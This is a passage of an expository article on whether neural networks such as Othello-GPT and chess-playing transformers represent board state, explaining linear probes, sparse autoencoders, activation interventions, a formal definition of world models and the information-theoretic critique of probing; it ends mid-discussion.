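# Linear probes and sparse autoencoders as tests of whether a neural network represents the state of the world

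## What the question is, and how the two tools work

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are methods for finding out what a neural network has learned by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers use both to look for a record of the *world state*, the situation behind the network's input. The best-studied case is a network trained to predict a legal next move in the board game Othello, given only the list of moves so far. It does this almost without error. Which moves are legal depends on the discs' positions and colours, which the list does not directly show. The network either works out the board position or has a way to predict legal moves without it.

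Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built this network, Othello-GPT, to study a dispute about language models on a small scale. The dispute is over whether a model produces fluent text from "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between words, or has formed some internal picture of the process that produced the text it learned from. This is hard to settle using language itself, because nobody can write down the full state of affairs behind an ordinary paragraph. In Othello, a short program can compute the true board position after any list of moves, so researchers can compare that position with what they find inside the network.

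### Othello and Othello-GPT

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game lasts at most 60 moves and ends when neither player can move. Whoever has more discs wins.

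The position is hard to read off the moves because discs change colour. In Li and colleagues' numbering, black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Suppose black opens on C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. If white answers on C6, D5 turns white again, but if white answers on C4, D4 turns white and D5 stays black. The colour of D5 therefore depends on white's answer, even though D5 appears in neither list of moves. It is much easier to tell whether a square is occupied, since a square outside the centre is occupied only if it appears in the list.

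Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has 8 layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million adjustable parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square except the four in the centre. The network is given no information that C4 is next to C5, or that there is a board at all. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, so the data reflect the rules of the game but no strategy. On new games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. For a second version, trained on about 112,000 championship games, the figure was 5.17%.

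Memory alone cannot account for this. Li and colleagues trained a network on a new set of games, none of which opened on C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the network's error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it was not trained on. Some of the test positions may have occurred in training, because different move orders can lead to the same position, but the network receives only moves. The experiment does not show what the network computes instead of recalling stored games.

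### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the one before. An *activation* is the list, or vector, that the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Othello-GPT has one vector of 512 numbers for every move in the game so far. The vector begins as an embedding, a learned set of numbers for that move. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier moves, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer ℓ is

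h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which carries information between layers but does no processing itself. After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the vector at the latest move into a score for each of the 60 possible next moves.

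If we rotated the whole space of these 512 numbers, and rotated the weights that read from and write to it in the same way, the network would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect a single number, such as number 17, to stand for square D5. If the numbers encode the colour of D5, it probably lies along some *direction*, a weighted combination of many numbers, and the researcher has to find out which. Probes find directions using labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders look for them without labels.

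### Probes

A *probe* is a classifier (or, for numerical properties, a regressor) that takes activations as its input and predicts a property that the researcher has chosen. A *linear probe* computes

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the activation, W holds one row of weights for each possible answer and b holds one constant for each. The product Wh + b gives every answer a score, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total.

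In a simplified example, the activation h = (3, 4) has two numbers instead of 512, and the property is the state of one square. If the weights are (1, 0) for black, (0, 1) for white and (0, 0) for empty, and the constants are 0, 0 and 2, then the scores are 3, 4 and 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so the probe predicts white.

To train the probe, the researcher runs the network on many games, stores the activations together with the true state of the square, and adjusts W and b to lower the average loss. The network's own weights stay frozen. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the right answer. In the example, it is 0.41 if the square is white and 1.41 if it is black. The probe is then judged on examples held back from training; Li and colleagues held back a fifth of theirs. Its score means little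 without a baseline, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 53% of the time on their data.

A *nonlinear probe* has at least one hidden layer between the activation and the output. Li and colleagues used softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe respond to combinations of activation values. Suppose a square is black when the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, so every linear probe misclassifies at least one of the four points. A hidden layer that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) separates them, because its two outputs sum to 2 for the black cases and 0 for the white ones. Researchers have long disputed whether a nonlinear probe's success is due to the network or to the probe.

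The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio also found that, in a network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on untrained layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Because random transformations alone can make an input easier to classify, probe results call for caution, and many later studies include a *random-network baseline*, which applies the same probe to an untrained network.

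Probing also depends on a good guess, because the researcher has to decide beforehand which property to look for, as Belinkov points out. The form of the labels can also matter a great deal. Linear probes could read Othello-GPT's board once researchers labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) recounts.

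### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no such guess. It is a second, separate network that learns to take activations apart and put them together again, using only a few pieces at a time from a large stock. In the standard form that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, apply to chess and Othello networks, an encoder computes a list of strengths f and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

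f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1, and the columns together form the *dictionary*. An *SAE feature* is one of these directions together with its strength on a given input. The dictionary is larger than the activation, commonly four to eight times as large for the middle layers of a language model according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Training minimises

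‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The second term is the *sparsity penalty*. It pushes most strengths to zero on any one input, and λ sets how hard it pushes.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is larger than the space because of *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If features overlap slightly, each active one also registers faintly as some of the others, but this does little harm as long as few are active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most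 of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons that respond to several unrelated things, often taken as a sign of superposition, can arise without it.

An autoencoder can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) from the probe example using a single feature. In this example, the autoencoder has three directions, d₁ = (−1, 0), d₂ = (0, −1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), which also serve as its encoder weights, and its constants are zero. The encoder's sums are −3, −4 and 5, which ReLU turns into strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Strengths of 3, 4 and 10 would also reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty favors the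 first solution because its strengths add up to 5 rather than 17.

Now suppose two features are active at once, d₁ at strength 2 and d₃ at strength 5. The activation is (1, 4) and the encoder's sums are −1, −4 and 3.8, so the autoencoder misses d₁ and underestimates d₃'s strength. A better encoder could separate the two features in this case, but this kind of overlap is why the method relies on features rarely occurring together.

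The penalty also makes strengths too small. With λ = 1, the total loss on (3, 4) is lowest when the third strength is 4.5 instead of the correct 5, because this reduces the penalty by 0.5 and adds only 0.25 of error. Researchers call this *shrinkage*, and several newer designs avoid it. A Top-k autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

The sparse autoencoder outputs a feature number and a strength, such as "feature 3 at 5", but not what feature 3 stands for. To work that out, the researcher has to collect the inputs on which the feature is active and look for what they share. For instance, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to find a feature of a chess network that is active when the player to move has a knight on f3.

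### Four meanings of "the network encodes the state"

Researchers in this field often write that a network "encodes" or "represents" the board, but those words cover claims of very different strength. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) classifies how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use the term "representation", and three of the meanings below follow its scheme. The scheme also treats whether information is relevant to the system's task as a separate question. In Othello, information about the board is clearly relevant because the position determines which moves are legal.

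The weakest claim is that the information is *present*, meaning that the activations depend statistically on the state, so some method could recover it. This claim is easy to satisfy. The list of moves completely determines the position, so even a network that only copied its input forward would meet it. A successful probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the property in the training examples. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that were meant to detect whether a sentence is true but failed on negated sentences, which suggests that they were detecting some correlate of truth.

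A stronger claim is that a *simple readout* recovers the state. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina. Its signals contain the identity of an object in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Later stages of the visual system make it available to a linear decoder. Alain and Bengio measured the same kind of change in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The error of their linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, by the data processing inequality, so the error fell because the information was in a form that a linear probe could use more easily.

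Either claim can be true even if the network never *uses* the state, because information can sit in an activation in a convenient form while nothing later in the computation depends on it. Researchers test for use with an *intervention*, in which they change an activation in the middle of a run and observe the effect on the output. In the two-number example, moving the activation from (3, 4) to (4, 3) swaps the probe's probabilities for black and white. If the network's predicted moves then change to those that are legal with a black disc on that square, its output depends on the information the probe detects. Li and colleagues made such changes by gradient descent. They picked a target board that differed from the real one in a single square, then shifted the activation in small steps in whatever direction lowered the probe's loss for that target. They had to repeat the change at each later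 layer, because those layers also use earlier information that the change had not affected, and they would otherwise have partly undone it.

Finally, the state may *dominate the geometry* of the activations, meaning that differences in the state account for most of the variation among them. A property can account for more of the variation than another without being more important to the network's task. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify two properties of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated one. The network needed both equally and classified both correctly on every test example, but in the layer just before the output, the simple property explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%.

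A nonlinear probe tests whether the information is present, a linear probe tests whether a simple readout recovers it, and an intervention tests whether the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder mostly finds the features with the highest variance in the network's activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that rebuilding these features lowers the autoencoder's reconstruction error most, so it may miss others that matter just as much to what the network computes.

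## The view that a simple readout shows the state is represented

On this view, a network represents the board if a simple function of its activations gives the position, and if editing the activations to give a different position changes the network's moves to match. Both conditions are needed because information that a probe can read may play no part in the computation, and an edit that changes the output may only have damaged the network. Neither explanation fits well when an edit to one square makes the network predict just the moves that are legal on the new board.

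Kenneth Li, who led the first Othello-GPT study, explains the reasoning with a parable in a 2023 article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* Two friends play Othello indoors and call out their moves. A crow outside the window, which cannot see the board, starts calling out moves that are nearly all legal. The friends find that the crow has laid out two kinds of seed in a grid that matches their current position. One friend rearranges some of the seeds, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new position. Li concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, but does not claim that it understands the game. In the parable, finding the seeds represents training a successful probe, and moving them represents editing the network's activations.

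### The first experiments on Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20.4% at any layer, not far below the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did much better. Their error was 11.3% after the network's first layer and fell to 1.7% after the seventh. On an untrained network, the hidden layer made almost no difference. For the network trained on championship games, the lowest error was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way".

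To test whether the network uses this information, they edited the activations by gradient descent until the probe gave a different colour for one square. For example, if black opens on C5 and captures D5, white can play C4, C6 or E6. If an edit turns D5 back to white, C6 is no longer legal because it traps nothing, but B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each traps a black disc against D5. The input is still the single move C5. If the network bases its predictions on the board that the probe reads, its top five moves should now be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5.

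Li and colleagues scored 1,000 edits on boards that legal play can reach. For each edit, they took as many of the network's highest-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per edit, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited network's predictions against the edited boards. Because the two lists are equally long, each illegal move included means a legal move left out. Errors therefore come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

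Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game reaches. The C5 example is one of these, since an opening move always captures a disc and this one captured none. The average error was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is the study's strongest result because no training game contained these boards, so the network cannot have stored the right answers for them. Its later layers must compute legal moves from the edited activations in a way that generalizes to new positions. They may still do this piecemeal, since whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of squares running out from it, and most of those lines will have occurred in training even if the whole board never did.

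The edits worked best when they started at the fourth layer and continued to the last. Starting earlier changed activations from which the probes could not yet read the board reliably, and starting much later left the network too few layers to compute new moves.

They also used the edits to map which squares a prediction depends on, changing the occupied squares one at a time and recording how far the probability of the network's top move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always those holding the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line, which make the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered. This is plausible, since expert players choose their moves with the whole position in mind.

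The weak point in this evidence was the probes' hidden layer. The probes became more accurate as Li and colleagues added hidden units, so a sceptic could argue that the probes computed part of the board state instead of reading it from Othello-GPT.

### Linear probes and vector addition

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that changing the labels removes the need for a hidden layer in the probe. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's side, so a black disc's label alternates each turn even when nobody captures it. With these labels, linear probes on the same Othello-GPT classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear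 Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same in a network they trained themselves, with accuracies of 99.5% for the new labels and 75.8% for the old.

Editing became simpler too. A linear probe has one direction for each state of each square, and Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding the direction for the state they wanted:

h′ = h + αp,

where h is the activation, p is the direction and α sets the size of the push. They did this at every layer they edited. On a benchmark of 1,000 cases, flipping a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the 0.12 from gradient descent, and far below the 2.72 without an edit. They also tried erasing a disc by pushing its square towards "empty". The average error was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for gradient descent and 2.73 without an edit.

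These edits, made by vector addition, are better evidence than the earlier ones made by gradient descent. Gradient descent searches for some activation that satisfies the probe, and it might find one that changes the network's output for reasons unrelated to the board. Vector addition adds only the probe's own direction, with no search, so a successful edit indicates that later layers respond to that direction in much the same way as the probe.

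A linear readout also helps researchers trace where information comes from, because the residual stream is a sum and any linear function of it splits into separate contributions from each part of the network. Nanda and colleagues used this to explain how Othello-GPT tracks empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy the moves played so far to later positions. The vectors they write for a played square point almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 is exactly opposite). The probe's accuracy at distinguishing empty from occupied squares rises from 76.8% before this attention step to 98.9% after it. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the labels "mine" and "yours".

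Linear probes could also read which discs the latest move had captured, although nobody had expected the network to record this separately. Subtracting the "captured" direction for one of those discs shifted the network's predictions towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not been captured. The edit reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, though the effect was less clean than for the board itself.

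In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that these models, like Othello-GPT, learn the board.

### Chess and the skill of the players

Most of the evidence from Othello comes from networks trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) recounts that the same methods gave poor results on the version trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small. Chess offers far more games, so Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks received each game as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. They produced legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the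 time. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not reproducing stored games.

A chess square can be blank or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possible states. Karvonen trained separate linear probes for white's and black's turns, following the "mine" and "yours" scheme. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for probes on untrained networks. Since many squares are blank, a probe can be accurate overall but do poorly on the pieces. Karvonen therefore also calculated F1 scores, which combine missed pieces and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, for each kind of piece. Every score was above 0.97 for the trained networks, while the score for knights was only about 0.5 for the untrained ones.

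To test whether the networks used this board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. If a network was about to move the pawn on c2, for example, Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, left the text of the game unchanged, and sampled five new moves. A move counted as a success if it was legal on a board without the pawn. Over 5,000 positions, the success rate was about 41% without the edit, mostly because the networks kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised it to 90% for the smaller network and 92% for the larger.

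The remaining failures show that the intervention is imprecise. After one deletion, the probe's readings for the other pawns also became less distinct. Karvonen used the same size of push in every position, and found that choosing the best size for each move would have raised the success rate to about 98%. That figure is an upper limit, because it comes from trying several sizes and keeping whichever one works.

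Karvonen also tested whether the chess networks represented the players' skill, as measured by Elo rating. The dataset included these ratings, but the networks never received them. A linear probe on the larger network could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. This task left out the middle of the scale, where most of the players were. When predicting the rating itself, the probe had an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network. The networks' estimate of skill is therefore much rougher than their record of the board. Estimating skill is also a different kind of achievement, because the moves determine the board exactly but give only statistical evidence about who is playing.

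Editing this estimate changed how well the networks played. Karvonen averaged the activations separately for 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector". In ordinary games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, adding the vector raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. Adding the vector helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen attributes this to random moves looking like the play of beginners, so that the network predicts the moves a beginner would make next. The skill probe did classify 99.4% of these games as low-skill. A vector taken from the linear probe's weights worked almost as well as the one made from averages, with a win rate of 42.2%.

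### A formal definition

*MetaOthello* (2026) probes and edits transformers trained on several versions of Othello's rules. It notes that researchers in this field have converged on a working definition of a *world model* as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, express this definition as a set of equations, with extra conditions to rule out trivial cases. In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a model that predicts the effects of actions.

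They define a world model by what happens inside a network, not by its accuracy. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, but they argue that it would be unhelpful to say this program models the game. In their view, disputes about world models are really about how a system reaches its answers, and often about whether it will stay accurate on inputs unlike the test data. The table fails on any sequence it does not list. Nothing in it stands for a single square, so nobody could change one square and get the right moves for the new position.

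The definition starts with a world, W, which can be anything on which one can define a function. An observation function, α, turns a state of the world, w, into the network's input, α(w). The network is a function f from inputs X to outputs Y. Cutting it at some layer splits it in two: f₁ turns the input into activations Z, and f₂ turns the activations into the output, so that

f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)).

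M is a simplified picture of the world, such as a board position, and there are two ways to reach it. A modelling function φ₁ computes it directly from the world, and a readout g computes it from the activations. The activations contain the world model M if both give the same result for every state of the world:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w).

The table below applies these terms to Othello-GPT and to an example that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use. The example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

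| Part | Othello-GPT | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| World, W | The game, including the board | Reviewers and their feelings |
| Observation function, α | Writing down each move | Writing and collecting reviews |
| Input, X | List of moves | Text of the review |
| Activations, Z | Residual stream at one layer | Values of the neurons |
| Output, Y | Scores for the next move | Next character |
| World model, M | "Mine", "yours" or "empty" for each square | The reviewer's sentiment |
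| Modelling function, φ₁ | Reading the position off the board | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| Readout, g | Linear probe | Value of one neuron |

Without restrictions on g and φ₁, any network would satisfy the equation, because a researcher could choose any function as g and define φ₁ to match its output. The definition therefore requires both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. For g, the class might be all linear functions, the values of single neurons, or networks with a limited number of hidden units. If g were very complicated, its success would show only that the input held enough information to reconstruct M and that f₁ had preserved it.

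Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁, because nobody has a mathematical description of reviewers and their feelings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest accepting any function that a person can easily understand, and admit that this is vague. The problem hardly arises in board games, where everyone agrees on what a position is. For a language model, the choice of φ₁ depends a good deal on the researcher's judgement.

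### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

A network can meet this definition trivially, because the input may already contain the model. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. If g is linear, there must be no linear function k for which k(x) = g(f₁(x)).

Word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words, capture relations by arithmetic. For example, the difference between the vectors for "France" and "Paris" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "Italy" and "Rome". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that much of this structure is already in the *co-occurrence statistics*, the counts of how often each word appears near each other word. Simple linear projections of these counts do almost as well as the finished embeddings. A network that received the counts as input could pass them on unchanged, and a linear probe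 would still find the relation between countries and capitals. For the same reason, they hold that linear readouts of places and dates from language models are not yet evidence of a learned world model.

They give a second example from dynamical systems, where a series of partial measurements can determine the whole state. Floris Takens proved that if n numbers describe the state, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct it. A pendulum's state is an angle and a speed, so five readings are enough. A network that takes in five readings already has the full state in its input, although perhaps not in a linear form.

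In Othello, part of the board fails this test. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, as Li and colleagues noted in the original study, so only the colours can count as learned. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on a summary of each game that recorded which player had placed each disc but ignored all captures. These classifiers correctly labelled 80% of squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe on Othello-GPT scored only 74% with the same labels, so its success required no knowledge of captures. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the summary gave 81% and the linear probe 99%, so the relabelled result passes the test, closing 92% of the gap between the summary and a perfect score.

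The network's output may also contain the world model. If researchers train a network to judge the sentiment of a text, finding sentiment in its activations is unsurprising because the task requires it. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function of the output would give the same result as g. (Here, "emergent" does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.) The board in Othello-GPT meets this condition because many different positions can have the same list of legal moves.

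A single experiment can produce some results that meet the condition and others that don't. *From States to Dynamics* reports that linear probes on Othello-GPT can separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc would be trapped, and playing a move that only the opponent could make. Legality is close to what the network's output already expresses, so finding it in the activations adds little. Finding the kind of violation is more interesting, because the training task did not require the network to score one illegal move differently from another.

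The last condition is that the network uses the model. With hundreds of dimensions to choose from, a linear probe may well find a direction that matches the world but that f₂ ignores. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *causally complete* if it fully determines the output, so that for some function φ₂,

f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)).

They doubt that anyone will find such a model in a system like ChatGPT. A world model is simply *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output that varies from case to case. The neuron in the review network meets this weaker standard because it determined the tone of the text, though not each character. The network wrote positive reviews when Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron's value at one, and negative reviews when they fixed it at zero.

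Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing this relation on activations that no real input produces, as the edits to unreachable boards did. Some Othello networks fail this test. Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller versions, and the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of the full-sized one, where their accuracy was 91%. But editing that board did not change the one-layer network's moves in the expected way. In a four-layer network with one head per layer, the edits worked much as they did in the full-sized one, except in the last two layers, where they had little effect even though probes are most accurate there. By those layers, the network has probably already used the board to choose its moves.

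Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately, and a network may combine a world model with cruder shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this, and treat an approximate match as evidence for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour. They also allow for *local* world models, which hold only for some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose language models have local ones at best.

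Othello-GPT seems to use more than one method to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes could first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the network's legal moves were first correct. If the network always worked out its moves from the board, the board should be readable at an earlier layer. From about the thirtieth move, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. The network still used the board late in the game, however, because edits to its board representation after move 30 left an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without them.

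## The view that probing measures information, so the strongest probe is best

The definition of a world model in the previous section allows only simple readouts. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue instead that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They were studying grammar in language models, but their argument applies to any property, and it has an awkward consequence for Othello.

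### Every probe gives a lower bound

People often describe probing as a way to find out how much information activations hold about a property. Pimentel and colleagues take this description literally. In information theory, the uncertainty about a state S is its *entropy*,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of each possible value. A square that is equally likely to be black or white has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* between the state and the activations A is the average amount by which knowing the activation reduces this uncertainty:

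I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A).

Nobody can calculate H(S|A) directly for a real network, because it depends on the true probability of each state given each activation. A probe estimates those probabilities, and its expected cross-entropy loss is never smaller than H(S|A). The excess is the average *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It follows that

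I(S;A) ≥ H(S) − the probe's loss.

Suppose a linear probe predicts the colour of the black-or-white square with a loss of 0.7 bits. The activations then hold at least 0.3 bits of information about the colour. If a larger probe reduces the loss to 0.1 bits, they hold at least 0.9 bits. Both lower bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the true amount. As long as the researcher measures the loss on enough held-out examples, a stronger probe cannot overestimate the information, so there is no reason to prefer a weaker one.

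In 2019, Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe can predict the structure only by using information in the representation, so in their terms learning the task and finding the information are the same. They also doubt that counting layers ranks probes well by complexity, since a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough.

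The argument is a good reason to distrust negative results from weak probes. For example, a researcher who had stopped after Li and colleagues' first linear probes might have concluded that Othello-GPT has no usable representation of the board.

### Why a network that only preserves its input would pass

The argument causes more trouble for positive results. A network computes its activations from its input X and nothing else, so the data processing inequality applies:

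I(S;A) ≤ I(S;X).

The network can lose information about the state but cannot add any. In Othello, the input X is the list of moves, which determines the board state S exactly. H(S|X) is therefore zero, and I(S;X) equals H(S), the maximum possible.

For example, suppose black opens on C5 and white then picks one of the three legal replies with equal probability. Only C6 turns D5 white again, so the colour of D5 has an entropy of about 0.92 bits. Activations that simply listed the two moves would hold all 0.92 bits. The probe would only have to output "white" if the second move was C6 and "black" otherwise.

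In a longer game, the probe would have to recover the moves from the activation and then compute the board from them, turning over the captured discs. Such a probe would make no errors, so it would be the best one available by Pimentel and colleagues' rule, even though all the tracking of the board would happen in the probe itself.

This matters in practice only if real networks preserve their input. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that a network never produces exactly the same activation for two different inputs. If so, the input can in principle be recovered from the activations, and the inequality becomes an equality. BERT, the language model they studied, would then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences it receives.

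In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, such as GPT models. With probability one, a network with random weights produces different activations at the last position for different inputs, and this remains true after any finite number of training steps. The proof requires smooth activation functions and treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, so they also tested real language models on 100,000 prompts. In about 5 billion pairwise comparisons, they found no two prompts with the same activation. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations at every position in one layer. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

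An untrained Othello-GPT should therefore hold as much information about the board as the trained one, but Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were far more accurate on the trained network. If mutual information is what matters, we learn nothing about the networks from this gap, only that the probes on the untrained one recovered less of the available information. Asking whether a network encodes the board also becomes nearly pointless, because almost any transformer that receives the moves does, and we can know this without a probe.

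Pimentel and colleagues draw the same conclusion about language. They write that, under their definition, looking for syntax in BERT's activations is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance.

### Control functions and information gain

They still see a use for probes, which is to compare activations with a baseline. A *control function* c takes an activation and removes part of what it contains. The *gain* is the information about the property that this removes:

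gain = I(S;A) − I(S;c(A)).

The control functions kept each word's identity and discarded its context, so the gain measures how much the rest of the sentence helps to determine, for example, whether "love" is a noun or a verb.

They estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 deep probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the part of speech of a word had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, while a probe on fastText vectors, which represent words without their context, left 0.39 bits. The gain was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. For labeling the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, the gain in English was 12%, the largest of any language tested.

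For parts of speech, the estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages, and as low as −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true gain cannot be negative, because removing something from an activation never adds information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to finite training sets, which left the probes on BERT further short of the ideal probe than the probes on fastText. The experiments therefore partly measured how easy the information was to extract, which they had excluded from their theory. They end the paper by recommending that future work focus on ease of extraction instead of the amount of information.

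Pimentel and colleagues show that, with perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that a whole sentence adds to a single word, which is a fact about the language rather than the network. For Othello, an equivalent control function would keep only the summary Garg used, which ignores captures. The gain would then measure how much captures affect the board, and it would be the same for every network that preserves its input.

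With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", a nonlinear probe closed 45% of the gap between the score from that summary and a perfect score. This figure is informative only because Garg's probes were limited, since a perfect probe would close the whole gap even on an untrained network.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the terms of the lower bound:

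the probe's loss = H(S) − I(S;A) + KL divergence.

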